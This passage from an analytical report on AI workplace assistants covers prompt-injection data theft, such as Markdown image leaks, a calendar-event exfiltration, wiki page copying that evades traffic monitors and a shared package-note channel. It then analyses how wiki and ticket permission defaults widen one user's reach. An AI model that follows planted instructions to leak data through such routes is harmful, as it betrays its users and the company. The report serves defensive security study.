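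| Rovo, uploaded document, 2026 | The author of the document | The user who uploaded it | A web request |
| RovoBlast, 2026 | Anyone who could send a link | The employee who clicked it | A web request, in one case for an image |

Images are a common way to leak data because software often loads them automatically. Many assistants write answers in Markdown, a plain-text format that can include the address of an image. When the chat window displays the answer, the user's browser requests the image from that address. If the address contains confidential text, the request sends that text to the server. In EchoLeak the browser made the request, so removing Copilot's own web access would not have stopped the leak. Microsoft did restrict which sites the browser could load images from, but the researchers bypassed the restriction through one of Microsoft's own services. PromptArmor says Rovo also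 displays Markdown images and calls this a second possible way to leak data, though it didn't demonstrate a full attack using them.

An attack doesn't need a web request if the assistant can write somewhere the attacker can read. For example, an attacker who is a customer can open the ticket where the assistant posts its answer. In the Gemini attack, the assistant created a calendar event and put a summary of the victim's private meetings in its description. The Hacker News quotes Miggo as saying that many company calendars would have made the new event visible to the attacker. The victim saw only a harmless reply. Google has since fixed the flaw.

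In a wiki, an open page can serve the same purpose. The salesperson's instruction could tell the assistant to copy what it finds in the human resources pages onto another open page. If the manager has permission to edit that page and the assistant doesn't ask her to approve the change, the salesperson can read the copy from her own account. The data stays inside the company, so a tool that monitors outgoing traffic would not detect the copying. An attacker can therefore use open pages both to plant instructions and to collect the results.

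Praetorian, a security company that The Hacker News quotes, warns that attackers can also extract data through any field, log, database entry or file that the model can write to. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* describes an attack that Check Point Research carried out through an internal store of software packages. ChatGPT ran code for different accounts in separate containers, isolated environments that couldn't contact one another. But every container could attach notes to items in the store and read notes left by others. In the demonstration, ChatGPT took email data from a victim's connected Gmail account and left it in the store for the attacker's session to collect. Text too long for one note could be split across several. OpenAI has fixed the flaw.

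### What a read permission leaves open

Willison uses the name "lethal trifecta" for the three properties that together make these thefts possible: an assistant can read private data, it reads text from people its users have no reason to trust, and it can communicate with the outside. Atlassian's MCP server had all three because it could read internal content, read public tickets and reply to them, even though Atlassian described it as keeping data "within permissioned boundaries". Willison regards any such combination as insecure by design, and he recommended requiring a person to confirm any reply that an attacker might see before the server posted it.

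Scoping affects only the private data, and it reduces that data without eliminating it. Blocking one route for data to leave may not be enough either. Varonis cites an attack called SearchLeak, in which data escaped through trusted services and the browser's behaviour even though the assistant had no internet access. "Communicating externally" therefore has to include whatever the surrounding software does with the assistant's output. If the attacker is a colleague, it also has to include writing to a page that the colleague can open.

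The history partly supports Willison's view. Slack, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI each fixed a particular attack route, and researchers kept finding similar ones in other products. But researchers rarely publish failed attempts, so a list of successful attacks can't show how often such attacks work or whether they are getting harder.

The underlying gap is much older than language models. In the 1970s David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, working on computer security for the US Air Force, set out rules for systems that held documents at several levels of secrecy. They saw that controlling who could read each document wasn't enough, because a Trojan horse run by a general could read a secret file with his clearance and copy it into an unclassified one.

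Their answer was to restrict writing too. Every person and document gets a number, with higher numbers for greater secrecy. In a simple version of the rules, a program running at level *p* may read a document at level *d* only if *d* ≤ *p*, and may write to a document at level *e* only if *p* ≤ *e*. So *d* ≤ *p* ≤ *e*, and the program can't put what it reads anywhere less protected. The second rule is often called "no write down". It works even if the program is malicious, because it doesn't depend on the program's purpose.

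Permission scoping provides only the first rule. Companies also control who may edit a page or comment on a ticket, but the engineer passed those checks too when her assistant handled the customer's complaint. A rule against writing down would block a comment containing the passwords, because the customer can read the ticket but not the passwords page.

The rule is easy to adapt to wikis, which mostly use groups instead of numbered levels. Let *R*(*x*) be the set of people who can read *x*. Text from page *x* may go to place *y* only if *R*(*y*) ⊆ *R*(*x*), meaning everybody who can read *y* can also read *x*. This would stop the assistant from copying human resources pages onto an open page. It would also stop the web requests in both Rovo attacks if the software treated opening a web address as writing to whoever runs the site.

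The rule would also block some useful work. A language model can mix anything it has read into its answer, so the software would have to assume that a reply might contain text from any page the model had read. In the invented company, all staff can read the refund policy but customers can't. If the engineer asked the assistant to use the policy in a reply to a customer's complaint, the rule would forbid the reply even if nobody had planted an instruction.

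## How to calculate what one user's access exposes

A company that lets its assistant write to customers accepts some risk that planted text will make the assistant leak internal information. According to premise 2, the loss will be tolerable because one user has access to only a small amount of information. Managers have to judge how much loss is tolerable, but they can calculate, at least roughly, how much one user can access.

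### The reach of one user

Let *o* be the share of wiki pages open to all staff. Suppose the company divides the remaining pages equally among *k* teams, with no page belonging to two teams and no employee working in two. An employee can read every open page and her own team's pages, so her reach, as a share of the wiki, is

*o* + (1 − *o*)/*k*

If the same attack works on *v* employees in different teams, the attacker gets the open pages once and the restricted pages of *v* teams. Their combined reach is

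*o* + (1 − *o*)*v*/*k*

The table uses invented numbers for a company with 20 teams. The last column gives the share of the wiki that scoping keeps from an attacker who controls one user's assistant.

| Pages open to all staff | One user's reach | Five users' combined reach | Protected when one user is attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.5% | 32.5% | 85.5% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 62.5% | 47.5% |
| 90% | 90.5% | 92.5% | 9.5% |

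Scoping greatly reduces exposure in the first row but only slightly in the last, where an assistant with no scoping would expose 100% of the wiki and a perfectly scoped one exposes 90.5%. Dividing the staff into smaller teams barely changes this, because reach can never fall below *o*. With 40 teams instead of 20, one user still reaches 90.25%. Restricting open pages reduces reach much more. Cutting the open share from 90% to 80% would lower one user's reach to 81%.

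The formula gives the average across teams even when they own different numbers of pages, because their shares always add up to 1 − *o*. In the invented company from earlier sections, an engineer reaches 95% of the wiki, a human resources manager 85% and a salesperson 80%. The average is 86.7%, which matches the formula for *o* = 80% and *k* = 3. The formula can also be used to estimate *o* from the average access. TechRadar's *Many employees can access millions of company files on their first day* cites an older Varonis estimate that the average employee could open about a fifth of a company's files. With 20 teams, that would mean about 16% of files were open to everyone.

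The assumption that teams don't overlap is less safe. Smetters and Good (2009) examined more than ten years of records from a company's document-sharing systems and found that people belonged to more access groups and email lists than earlier studies based on self-reports had suggested. An employee who can read the restricted pages of three teams has the same reach as three employees from different teams combined. In the wiki where 10% of pages are open to all staff, that raises her reach from 14.5% to 23.5%.

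The average user also has narrower access than the people an attacker would most like to reach. Managers often need several teams' pages, and some administrators can read nearly everything. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) found that about 5% of users had administrative access in many companies, but nearly 30% did in some. If a planted instruction affects five employees at random, the chance that at least one is an administrator is 23% at the 5% rate and 83% at the 30% rate. Oso's figures come from business software such as Salesforce, and a Confluence administrator can't necessarily open every space. Still, a company should separately calculate what its accounts with the widest access expose.

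### One instruction, many assistants

Each additional team adds (1 − *o*)/*k* to the share of pages the attacker can reach. That is 4.5 percentage points in the 10% wiki and 0.5 in the 90% wiki, where the first victim has already exposed nearly everything. An attack that spreads therefore adds the most exposure in the wiki that scoping protects best. Once the attack has worked on someone in every team, *v* equals *k* and the combined reach is 100%, however few pages are open.

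An attack can spread this way from a single open page, such as the salesperson's holiday page. *ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes how planted false information could spread further if a colleague saved Copilot's false answer in a new document, which Copilot could then use when answering other people. An instruction to steal data might not survive being summarised into a new document, but it doesn't need to be copied if enough people's questions lead their assistants to the original page.

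The table's figure for five users assumes the worst case, in which all five work in different teams. Five employees picked at random from 20 equal teams will sometimes include teammates, so their combined reach in the 10% wiki would average 30.4% instead of 32.5%. The difference is small enough to ignore in a rough estimate.

### Counting sensitive pages

So far the calculation counts a page about holiday rules the same as a page of salaries, so it can overstate or understate the wiki's risk.

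Take an invented wiki of 100,000 pages, of which 90,000 are open. One user in a company of 20 equal teams reaches 90,500 pages, which sounds terrible. Now suppose that 2,000 of the 100,000 pages are sensitive, and that the teams share the restricted sensitive pages equally. The same formula works for sensitive pages alone, with *o* replaced by the share of them that is open:

| Sensitive pages open to all staff | Open sensitive pages | Restricted sensitive pages in the user's team | Sensitive pages one user reaches |
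|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 95 | 195 |
| 60% | 1,200 | 40 | 1,240 |

The wiki is 90% open in both cases, but an attack through one user can reach more than six times as many sensitive pages in the second. A company can therefore keep its wiki mostly open and still benefit from scoping if it restricts the sensitive pages. Conversely, a wiki with only 10% of its pages open would be badly exposed if one of them gave new employees their passwords.

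The share of sensitive pages open to all staff therefore matters most, and companies have to measure it themselves. Atlassian's tools help with part of this. Atlassian's *How to check which spaces someone has access to* describes a report for Confluence Cloud administrators that lists the spaces a person can view and shows whether the access comes from the person's own account or from a group. The report omits any space that the administrator running it can't see, so it may understate the person's access. It also lists spaces rather than pages, and some pages in a space may have tighter restrictions. Administrators can check one page at a time, but only on the more expensive plans. For companies that run Confluence on their own servers, Atlassian's *Inspect permissions* describes a tool that shows a person's combined permissions from all grants.

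A sample would be enough for most purposes. Staff could draw 200 pages at random from a list of sensitive ones and try to open each from a test account that belongs to no team. If 120 open, about 60% of the listed pages are open to all staff, with a margin of error of roughly 7 percentage points. Making the list is harder than testing it, because nobody will remember writing some of the most damaging pages.

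### What one attack can collect

The number of pages a user can open is an upper limit on what an attacker could get through the assistant, because each search gives the model only the few most relevant passages. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025), a formal treatment of attacks on assistants that search before they answer, models each query as returning a fixed number of the most relevant documents. If a search returns ten pages, the attacker gets at most ten from that search, whether the user can open 1,450 pages or 9,050.

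The same work assumes that an attacker can query repeatedly, which weakens the limit. *Pirates of the RAG* (2024) presents an automated attack that runs on a home computer, needs no prior knowledge of the system, and chooses its queries to reach parts of a private collection that earlier queries missed. An attacker who can keep questioning a chatbot can reach more of the collection than one whose planted text may take effect during only a single request. The difference shrinks when the assistant can run several searches for one request, as Rovo can in its research modes.

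The exit route also limits how much text an attacker can get out. A password fits easily in a web address or a ticket comment, but a whole design document may take many attempts.

Reach still matters despite these limits, but its meaning changes. For an attacker who wants one particular sensitive page, reach is the chance that the employee whose assistant he controls can open it. In the example with 2,000 sensitive pages, that chance is about 10% when 5% of them are open to all staff and 62% when 60% are. Often the attacker won't need a particular page. Suppose ten of the sensitive pages each contain a key he could use, and these pages are as likely to be open to all staff as the rest. Even in the wiki where only 5% of sensitive pages are open to all staff, a randomly chosen employee has a 64% chance of being able to open at least one of the ten.

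Each system connected to the assistant adds to what a user can reach, and each has its own share of open content. Suppose a company's wiki has 10,000 pages, 10% of them open, and the company connects a SharePoint store of 50,000 files, half of them open. If the restricted content in each is split evenly among 20 teams, an employee on one team can reach 1,450 wiki pages and 26,250 files. Connecting SharePoint would therefore multiply the assistant's reach by about 19, even though the company had carefully restricted its wiki.

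### When one page opens another system

The formula also counts only what is exposed in the systems it includes, but a password found there can open other systems. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked passwords and keys, found that 28% of the leaks it recorded in 2025 were entirely outside code, in tools such as Slack, Jira and Confluence. It rated 56.7% of the secrets found only in those tools as critical, compared with 43.7% for leaks found only in code, according to The Hacker News' *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). Employees paste credentials into these tools while fixing urgent faults or helping new colleagues get started. Credentials on old pages may still work. Of the working secrets GitGuardian found in public code in 2022, 64% still worked four years later, according to its report of the same name (2026). Keys in private wikis may have a different lifespan,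 but companies have no obvious reason to replace them sooner.

The access such a key gives varies widely. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) studied credentials that organisations accidentally exposed on public websites. A bank exposed one set that gave full control of several of its cloud services, including databases and the service that stored its other secrets. Another set gave full access to the code repositories from which a supplier distributed firmware, the software built into devices. The study covered public websites rather than wikis, but a key gives the same access wherever someone finds it.

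A break-in at Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, shows how little an intruder may need to read. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas report in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* that the intruder got into the company's Confluence wiki and Jira ticket system with credentials stolen in an earlier breach at another company, which Cloudflare had failed to replace. No AI assistant was involved. The intruder searched the wiki for terms such as "secret", "token" and "remote access", then opened 202 of its 194,100 pages, about one in a thousand, and 36 of more than two million tickets.

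Cloudflare responded by replacing more than 5,000 credentials and rebooting every machine in its global network, partly because the intruder had also viewed source code. It found no sign that he had reached customer data, but it feared that the technical information would help him get back in, and it couldn't judge that danger from the number of pages he had opened. A company that tests premise 2 should therefore look for working credentials before it counts anything else. Removing a key from a page, and replacing the key in case someone has copied it, lowers the possible loss without changing anyone's permissions.

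### Access people have and access they use

Reach counts what a person is allowed to open, which is usually far more than she does open. Microsoft (2021) looked at cloud infrastructure in more than 150 organisations and found that over 90% of accounts used less than 5% of their permissions, a difference it called the permissions gap. Oso's study with the data-security company Cyera covered 2.4 million workers and found that, over 90 days, they opened 9% of the sensitive records they could reach.

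These two figures measure different things. Microsoft counted permissions, and as Oso explains, someone who may read documents and reads a single one has fully used that permission. Oso counted individual records, which is closer to what matters for a leak. In the invented wiki of 10,000 pages with 90% open, Oso's 9% would mean that an employee who can reach 9,050 pages opens about 815 of them in three months. A manager who estimated the potential damage based on the pages that employee normally opens would underestimate her reach by a factor of about eleven.

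An injected instruction can send the assistant to a page the employee has never opened, as long as the search finds it. Oso shows an agent reading 100% of the reachable records within seconds, but labels this an illustration, not a finding. Reading 100% is unrealistic for a wiki assistant that receives a few passages per search.

Oso also concludes that workers have ten times the access they need, but this doesn't follow from its data. An engineer may open the instructions for restoring a lost database once in three years and need them badly when she does, yet ninety days of records would count that page as unused. People also use a search assistant to find pages they haven't seen before, so limiting them to pages they already use would remove much of its value. The study is still a useful sign of how far permitted access can exceed normal use, though both companies sell products to fix the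 problem and the data come from business applications, not wikis.

### Whether hard-to-find pages are still protected

People open less than their permissions allow, partly because they don't know what exists. Security specialists call relying on that "security through obscurity". Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* argues that Copilot has ended it, and advises companies to assume that anything broadly accessible is now broadly discoverable.

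Directions on Microsoft (2024) reports that some organisations found Copilot returning sensitive information whose sharing they hadn't properly limited, but it is much less clear how often this happens.

This kind of exposure predates AI assistants. In 2015 Microsoft introduced Delve, an application that suggested documents to Office users before they searched for them. Microsoft's *Office Delve discover exactly what you need when you need it* (2015) said people could see only information they already had access to, and makers of AI assistants now promise the same almost word for word. According to Petri, people still complained that Delve exposed documents they would rather not have shared, a problem Petri blamed on careless permissions. The data-management company AvePoint was already warning that Delve could bring up sensitive files without anyone looking for them. Office 365 IT Pros'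 *How SharePoint Online Restricted Content Discovery Works* (2025) describes Copilot as even better than Delve at finding such documents.

The assistant weakens the already limited protection that obscurity provided, and how much it weakens it depends on who is looking. Obscurity did little to stop an intruder with a working account even before AI. The intruder at Cloudflare needed only the wiki's own search box and a few obvious words. Obscurity worked better against honest colleagues because they had no reason to type those words, but searching by meaning removes that protection.

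The change is greatest for an outsider who can plant text but has no account. He could never use the company's search box, so a badly placed page was safe from him even if staff could easily find it. If an employee's assistant follows his planted instruction, it searches on his behalf. Microsoft similarly warns that whoever takes over an account gains AI-assisted reconnaissance across every document that account can reach. In either case, a page still has to rank among the best matches for the attacker's query, so he may miss a password under the heading "Tuesday notes", but a company can't rely on that.

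Administrators can also hide a chosen site from organisation-wide search and from Copilot's chat without changing who may open its files, using a setting described in Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content*. Copilot can then reach fewer files than the user can, so the calculation for Copilot should leave the hidden ones out. Microsoft is removing an exception to the setting for files that the user recently viewed or edited, according to Collab365's *Microsoft tightens SharePoint restricted content discovery for Copilot*. The setting is off by default, can take more than a week to take full effect on a very large site, and doesn't stop Copilot from working on a document that the user already has open. Microsoft presents it as a way to gain time while a company corrects its permissions, because anyone with access can still open the files directly.

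## Default access settings in Confluence, Jira, Notion and SharePoint

Every employee can read at least the open pages, and many of those are open only because nobody changed their initial setting. Each product comes with a default access setting, which a company's administrators can replace with their own. Whoever creates a space, project or page can often choose a different setting for it.

Starting settings matter more as a wiki grows. Suppose a wiki has *N* pages, of which a share *o* is open, and staff add *m* pages and leave a share *d* of the new ones open. The open share becomes

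(*oN* + *dm*)/(*N* + *m*)

The invented company has 1,000 pages, 800 of them open. If its staff add another 1,000 and leave 95% of them at an open default setting, 1,750 of the 2,000 pages are open, or 87.5%. A salesperson who could read 800 pages can now read 1,750, although nobody decided to give her more access. If the wiki keeps growing this way, the open share approaches *d*, here 95%, however carefully the company restricted its first 1,000 pages.

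### A new Confluence space

Since about November 2025, new Confluence sites have controlled access to spaces only through roles, according to Atlassian's *Announcement* of the change, and older sites are moving from individual permissions to roles. Atlassian's *What are Confluence's roles?* lists four standard roles. Viewers can read and comment, Collaborators can also add and edit content, Managers control people and content, and Admins control everything in the space.

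An administrator can give a role to a person, a group or a user class, which is a set of people that Confluence updates automatically. The class "All Confluence users" contains everyone with access to Confluence. Companies often rename or stop using the group that once contained everyone, and Atlassian's *What are user classes?* explains that with this class, space administrators don't have to guess which group to use.

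On a Confluence site with default settings, everyone can read a new space. *Beware* (fonda, 2024) describes a digital agency that gave its clients accounts on its own Confluence site and tried to limit each client to certain spaces. After an employee created a space for one client, another client reported seeing it and getting notifications about it. Confluence had given access to the confluence-users group, which every account joined. Thiago P, from Atlassian's support team, replied that he believed this was by design but wasn't completely sure. In June 2025 he said without qualification that Confluence adds the default access group to all new spaces unless a company changes the setting.

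The evidence on editing is weaker. fonda reported that the group could view, create and delete pages. Atlassian's *Use permissions and restrictions*, an undated page about the older permissions, describes spaces and pages as open by default, "which means anyone can view, create, and edit content". Neither source covers sites that use only roles. Atlassian's current instructions explain how to change the role that everyone gets in new spaces, but not which role a new site starts with. That role matters for injection because any employee can plant text in a new space's pages if everyone is a Collaborator, but can only comment on them if everyone is a Viewer. Administrators can check their site's default role under "Defaults for new spaces".

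A company can't rely on a stricter default. Atlassian's *Set default access for all new spaces created* calls the default "just a recommended starting point". A space's administrators can add the All Confluence users class back if the company left it out, or raise its role from Viewer to Collaborator. Atlassian's *FAQ* on roles explains that Confluence stops people from assigning a role with permissions they don't hold, but this doesn't restrict someone who already administers the space, such as the employee who created it.

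When older sites finish moving to roles, Confluence will give a fallback role to every person and group still on the old permissions. The site's administrators configure this role beforehand. If it allows more than the old permissions did, many people will gain permissions at once without any action by a space administrator.

By default, new sites also allow public links, which let anyone on the internet read a page without an account. The setting doesn't publish anything until somebody creates a link. It applies to new spaces whose creators accept the default configuration, and a space's administrators can turn it off or back on. If a page has a public link and the assistant can edit it, the assistant could expose internal information by writing it there.

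### A new Jira project

Atlassian now calls Jira's projects "spaces" and its tickets "work items", though many of its documents still use the old names. Jira has two kinds of project. Jira administrators control the permissions in company-managed projects, while team-managed projects leave them to the people who run the project.

A permission scheme, which many projects can share, lists who may do what in a company-managed project. The Browse Projects permission (now Browse Spaces) lets someone find a project and read its tickets. Atlassian's *How can I restrict users' access to a specific project*, last modified in May 2024, explains that the scheme for new projects grants this permission to any logged-in user. Everyone who can sign in can therefore read every new project until an administrator edits the scheme.

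The most detailed evidence on Jira's default write permissions is a community post from 2021 or earlier. *Default Jira Project Permissions* lists the settings of an untouched Jira site, on which any logged-in user could also create, edit, assign, move and comment on tickets. Only project administrators could delete tickets or change other people's comments. The post's read settings match Atlassian's document, which is some reason to trust its write settings, but Atlassian may have changed those since.

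Team-managed projects in Jira have three access levels. By default anyone can create one of these projects, according to Atlassian's *Create and edit team-managed spaces*, so an ordinary employee often chooses the level. The table is based on Atlassian's *Team-managed space permissions*.

| Access level | Who can read the tickets | What anyone on the site can do besides reading |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Anyone on the Jira site | Create tickets, edit, assign and move any ticket, comment, attach files |
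| Limited | Anyone on the Jira site | Comment, attach files |
| Private | Jira administrators and people added to the project | Nothing |

An employee who sets a project to Limited prevents colleagues from editing tickets, but they can still plant text in a comment or an attached file. The access levels also apply to software agents. Atlassian's *Manage how people and agents access your team-managed space* states that anyone on the site, "including agents", can view and comment in a Limited project.

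A new Jira project's initial access level seems to depend on its template. Atlassian's *Allow Project Access to set as Private by default*, a feature request in its issue tracker, lists Open as the default for business projects and for Kanban projects, which track work on a board. People creating a Scrum project, which organises work into short fixed periods, have to choose a level. According to another request, *Allow configuring default access for team-managed projects*, the Open default for business projects is behind a dropdown, "making it easy to miss". Atlassian announced in August 2020 that it had stopped working on that request.

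Both requests may be out of date, but a more recent forum answer agrees with them. Cobb (2026) asked in *Jira Security Free Plan* who counts as an administrator on a free site, and Trudy Claspill, a Community Champion, mentioned in her reply that team-managed projects default to Open.

Companies on Jira's Free plan can't customise project permissions. If a site has always been on that plan, everyone with access to Jira is an administrator of every project, according to Atlassian's *What is the Free Jira Cloud plan?*. An attacker who controls any one user's assistant can then reach everything in Jira, even with permission scoping (*o* is 100% in the formula for one user's reach). A company that moves from a paid plan to the Free plan keeps its existing permissions but can't change them until it upgrades again. A company whose Jira apps are all on the Free plan also has no audit log of changes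 to site-wide permissions.

### A new Notion page

In Notion, a new page's permissions depend on where its author puts it. Notion's *Sharing & permissions settings* explains that only the author can see a page in her Private section. A page in a teamspace, an area for one team, starts with the permissions set by the teamspace's owners. But everyone in the workspace (the company's whole Notion site) has to belong to its "default teamspaces" and can open the pages in them, so a salary plan that a manager happens to draft there would be open to people who shouldn't see it.

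An author can also share a single page with "Everyone at" the workspace. Other members can then find it by searching or open it from a link. Another setting hides the page from search results for members who haven't visited it and don't have the link, but they still have permission to open it.

A page shared with anyone who has its link can reach more people than its author expects. Notion warns that people without the link may still be able to open the page if a more widely shared one mentions, links to or contains it. People with "Full access" to a page can also share it with anyone they like.

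### A new SharePoint site

SharePoint has a built-in group called "Everyone except external users", which automatically includes every account in the organisation except guests. Whoever creates a team site makes it either private, with access limited to people the owners add, or public, which lets everyone in the built-in group read and edit the files. An owner can also add the group to a private site or a single folder later, which opens that content to every employee even though the site is still labelled private.

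An organisation-wide link to a file works for anyone in the organisation, but creating one doesn't put the file in everybody's search results. A colleague gains access by opening the link, and after that Copilot can find the file for her. By contrast, a grant to "Everyone except external users" gives every employee access immediately. The difference shrinks if somebody posts the link in a large chat channel and most of the company opens it.

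SharePoint administrators set the default type of link for sharing files. Many people accept the default, so two companies that use SharePoint can have very different numbers of organisation-wide links.

### How grants add up

A person may have access to a Confluence space under her own name, through several groups and through a user class. Confluence combines them all. If *G*₁, *G*₂, …, *G*ₙ are the sets of people who receive read access from each grant, the people who can read the space are

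*S* = *G*₁ ∪ *G*₂ ∪ … ∪ *G*ₙ

If any of these sets contains every employee, so does *S*. Removing the narrower grants then doesn't change who can read the space.

Suppose the invented company has a space for price negotiations, and its administrator wants to keep Ana, a salesperson, out of it. The space's access list includes Ana as a Viewer, the sales group as a Viewer, and All Confluence users as a Collaborator.

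| What the administrator does | Ana's remaining sources of access | What Ana can do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Her own entry, the sales group, All Confluence users | Read and edit |
| Removes Ana from the list | The sales group, All Confluence users | Read and edit |
| Removes the sales group | All Confluence users | Read and edit |
| Removes All Confluence users | None | Nothing |

Ana's access stays the same after the first removal, even though her name is gone from the list. Rovo would be applying the permissions correctly if it kept answering her questions from the negotiation pages. Her entry as a Viewer never limited her to reading, because Collaborator was the broader grant. Atlassian's *Assign space permissions* has a similar example with one user and one group, and advises administrators that they must revoke a permission everywhere in the space to truly revoke it.

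The last removal works, but it also shuts out everyone else whose only access came from the class, so the administrator first has to give the negotiators their own role. Even then, Ana can still read the space if it allows anonymous access, which admits people who haven't signed in. Atlassian's *Users can view a space regardless of its permissions* describes this problem and warns that a space can still allow anonymous access when the site-wide setting for it is off.

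Jira's permission schemes are also additive. An administrator might try to reserve a project for one team by adding that team to the list of people who can browse it. Atlassian's *Restrict space access to certain groups or users in Jira Cloud*, updated in November 2025, notes that all logged-in users can still open every project that uses the scheme unless she also removes the grant to them. Notion says that if a member has permission only to view a page and the author later gives everyone in the workspace full access, that member gets full access too.

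Confluence's page restrictions work in the opposite direction. To read a page, a person needs access to the space and has to satisfy the page's own restriction, and a restriction on a parent page also applies to the pages below it. If *R*₁ is the set of people whom the page's restriction admits and *R*₂ the set whom its parent's admits, the readers are

*S* ∩ *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂

Each further restriction in Confluence can only reduce the set of people who can read a page. If all 300 employees can read a space but only 12 of them can read a parent page, at most those 12 can read the pages below it. A company can therefore protect a few pages inside an open space. However, Atlassian notes that the space's administrators can see a list of restricted pages and remove the restrictions, even from pages they can't open themselves.

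In Notion, a new subpage inherits the permissions of the page above it unless someone changes them on the subpage itself. This saves work when a team builds a section under a restricted page, but it also means that anything colleagues add under an open page is open by default. Moving the top page to the Private section removes everyone else's access to that page but leaves the permissions granted for its subpages unchanged, so the subpages may stay open.

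### Why companies keep wikis open

Atlassian's main argument is that Confluence is "at its best when everyone can participate fully". *How to create a culture of knowledge sharing* adds that Atlassian runs its own wiki this way "so every employee has access to the company's collective knowledge". It presents the alternative as information hoarding, in which employees keep what they learn to themselves for their own gain. Atlassian's product instructions in *Manage how people access your team-managed space* also recommend keeping work open and tell readers to "Break down those silos!"

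Openness can also improve unfinished work. An Atlassian employee writes that a colleague who comes across a draft may leave a useful comment early on. Working openly frightened her at first, and she kept her introductory post private for days.

Open defaults also reduce access requests. Released's *Open by Default*, a software vendor's article, argues that new employees otherwise spend much of their time asking for permission to open documents. Administrators also want staff to reuse old work instead of repeating it. Gilmore (2025), in *Jira Space Restrict for External Users in a Group*, says most of his company's Jira projects are Open or Limited so new staff can easily see current and past projects, "for knowledge sharing and information reuse".

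None of these defenders measures the benefit, and Atlassian sells a product that becomes more useful as people share more. Still, the argument is convincing for ordinary pages. The engineer who asked Rovo about refunds could get an answer only because the team that wrote the refund policy had let her read it. If each team restricted its pages to its own members, the assistant would mostly tell people what their team already knew.

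The argument for open access is much weaker for salaries, passwords and legal disputes, and Atlassian doesn't claim otherwise. Thiago P named human resources, legal and IT as areas that companies may want to restrict. An open wiki with those exceptions can keep most of the benefit with much less exposure, provided somebody notices each page that needs restricting. Defenders of open defaults rarely discuss how easily such pages are missed. People ask for access when a page they need is closed, but nobody is blocked by a page that is too open, so nobody complains. The digital agency learned of its open spaces only because a client mentioned seeing one.

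Open editing needs a separate defence from open reading. Atlassian provides a page history in Confluence that records every change, so staff can see who edited a page and reverse the edit. This works well against vandalism and honest mistakes but poorly against injected instructions, because removing the planted text can't recover a password that the assistant has already sent out.

The case for openness also depends on "everyone" meaning colleagues. Gilmore was inviting external clients onto his Jira site and wanted to keep them out of other projects without making every project private. Atlassian offers guest accounts for such people, but guests can enter only one Confluence space and can't use Rovo, according to Atlassian's *Manage access to your Confluence site*. A client who needs two spaces must have a full account. In the discussion that fonda started, another administrator with such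 a client found that the full account was automatically added to the confluence-users group, which had access to more than 200 of his company's spaces.

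## Evidence on how loosely organisations set permissions

Default settings determine who can read a new page. After a few years of new groups, reorganisations and edits, a company's wiki may be much more or much less open than its defaults. Firms that sell security software claim that most companies' permissions are far too loose. If they are right about wikis and ticket systems, premise 2 fails for most companies, because one employee's assistant can reach much of what the company would least like to lose.

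The best test of the claim would be the share of a company's sensitive pages that every employee can open, but most published figures don't measure this.

### Varonis's scans of company files

Varonis, the company that found RovoBlast, has published the figures closest to that share. They come from the permissions on its customers' files rather than from surveys. Its *State of Data Security Report* (2025) covers 1,000 organisations, and *The Great SaaS Data Exposure* (2022) covers 717.

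| Year | What Varonis counted | Who could read it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Organisations with sensitive files open through Microsoft 365 Copilot | All employees | 90% |
| 2025 | Organisations with sensitive data open | Every user | 7 of 8 |
| 2025 | Sensitive folders, average per organisation | All employees | Over 25,000 |
| 2022 | Share of a company's cloud data | Every employee | 10% |
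| 2022 | Share of sensitive files in Microsoft 365 | Every employee | 9% |
| 2022 | Share of folders in Microsoft 365 | Every employee | 8% |

The first two results aren't quite consistent. A sensitive file that all employees can open is also sensitive data open to every user, so the first percentage shouldn't be higher than the second (87.5%) if both cover the same organisations. Varonis doesn't explain the discrepancy. It may have calculated the first percentage only for companies that use Microsoft 365, or it may count guests among "every user".

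All the organisations had let Varonis assess their data, so they weren't a cross-section of companies. Varonis' *AI is a Ticking Time Bomb for Your Data* (2025), the press release for the later report, gives the source as the company's own "data risk assessments", which Varonis offers free to potential customers. Varonis' *Exposed Cloud Data Is a $28 Million Cyber Risk* (2022) mentions a random sample for the 2022 figures, but Varonis drew it from those same assessments. Some companies probably ask for an assessment because they suspect a problem, which would make the results too high for companies in general. Others may ask because they take security seriously, which would make the results too low. The published material isn't enough to work out which effect is larger.

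The press release lists eleven products that Varonis examined, including Microsoft 365, Google Cloud, Salesforce and Slack, followed by "many others". Confluence, Jira and Notion are not among the eleven. Even if some assessments did include them, the Copilot result and the 2022 percentages for files and folders are about Microsoft 365, so they describe document stores, not wikis.

The same press release also states that 90% of *sensitive cloud data* is open to AI tools, while the report states that 90% of *organisations* have such data exposed. The report's claim is much weaker, because it could be true even if those organisations protected nearly all their data. It is also the only version consistent with the report's other findings.

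Data can also be "open to AI tools" even when its permissions are correct. For example, a scoped assistant can read a restricted salary file when the head of human resources asks about it. Varonis's most alarming result is that 99% of organisations have sensitive data "dangerously exposed to AI tools", but Varonis gives no definition that would exclude such cases.

### One exposed file, or a tenth of them

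A company counts towards the 90% whether it has left one sensitive file open or a million. Suppose it has *n* sensitive files and each has the same small chance *p* of being open to all staff, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is open is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

In 2022 Varonis found an average of 6,116 sensitive files in each terabyte of cloud data. A company with that many files that left one in 1,000 open would have a 99.8% chance of counting as exposed. If companies with that many files each left open only about one in 2,700, 90% of them would count as exposed.

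Real files aren't independent, because one open folder exposes everything in it. But even if each company keeps all its sensitive files in 100 folders, each with a single setting, a 2.3% chance of each folder being open is enough for 90% of companies to count as exposed.

The average of 25,000 open folders is harder to dismiss because it is too large to be a stray mistake. However, Varonis doesn't give the total number of sensitive folders, so the share that is open is unknown. A few very careless companies can also raise an average. In the 2022 sample, 7% of companies had more than 10,000 exposed files, and one had more than 1.5 million, which would add about 2,100 files to an average across all 717 companies.

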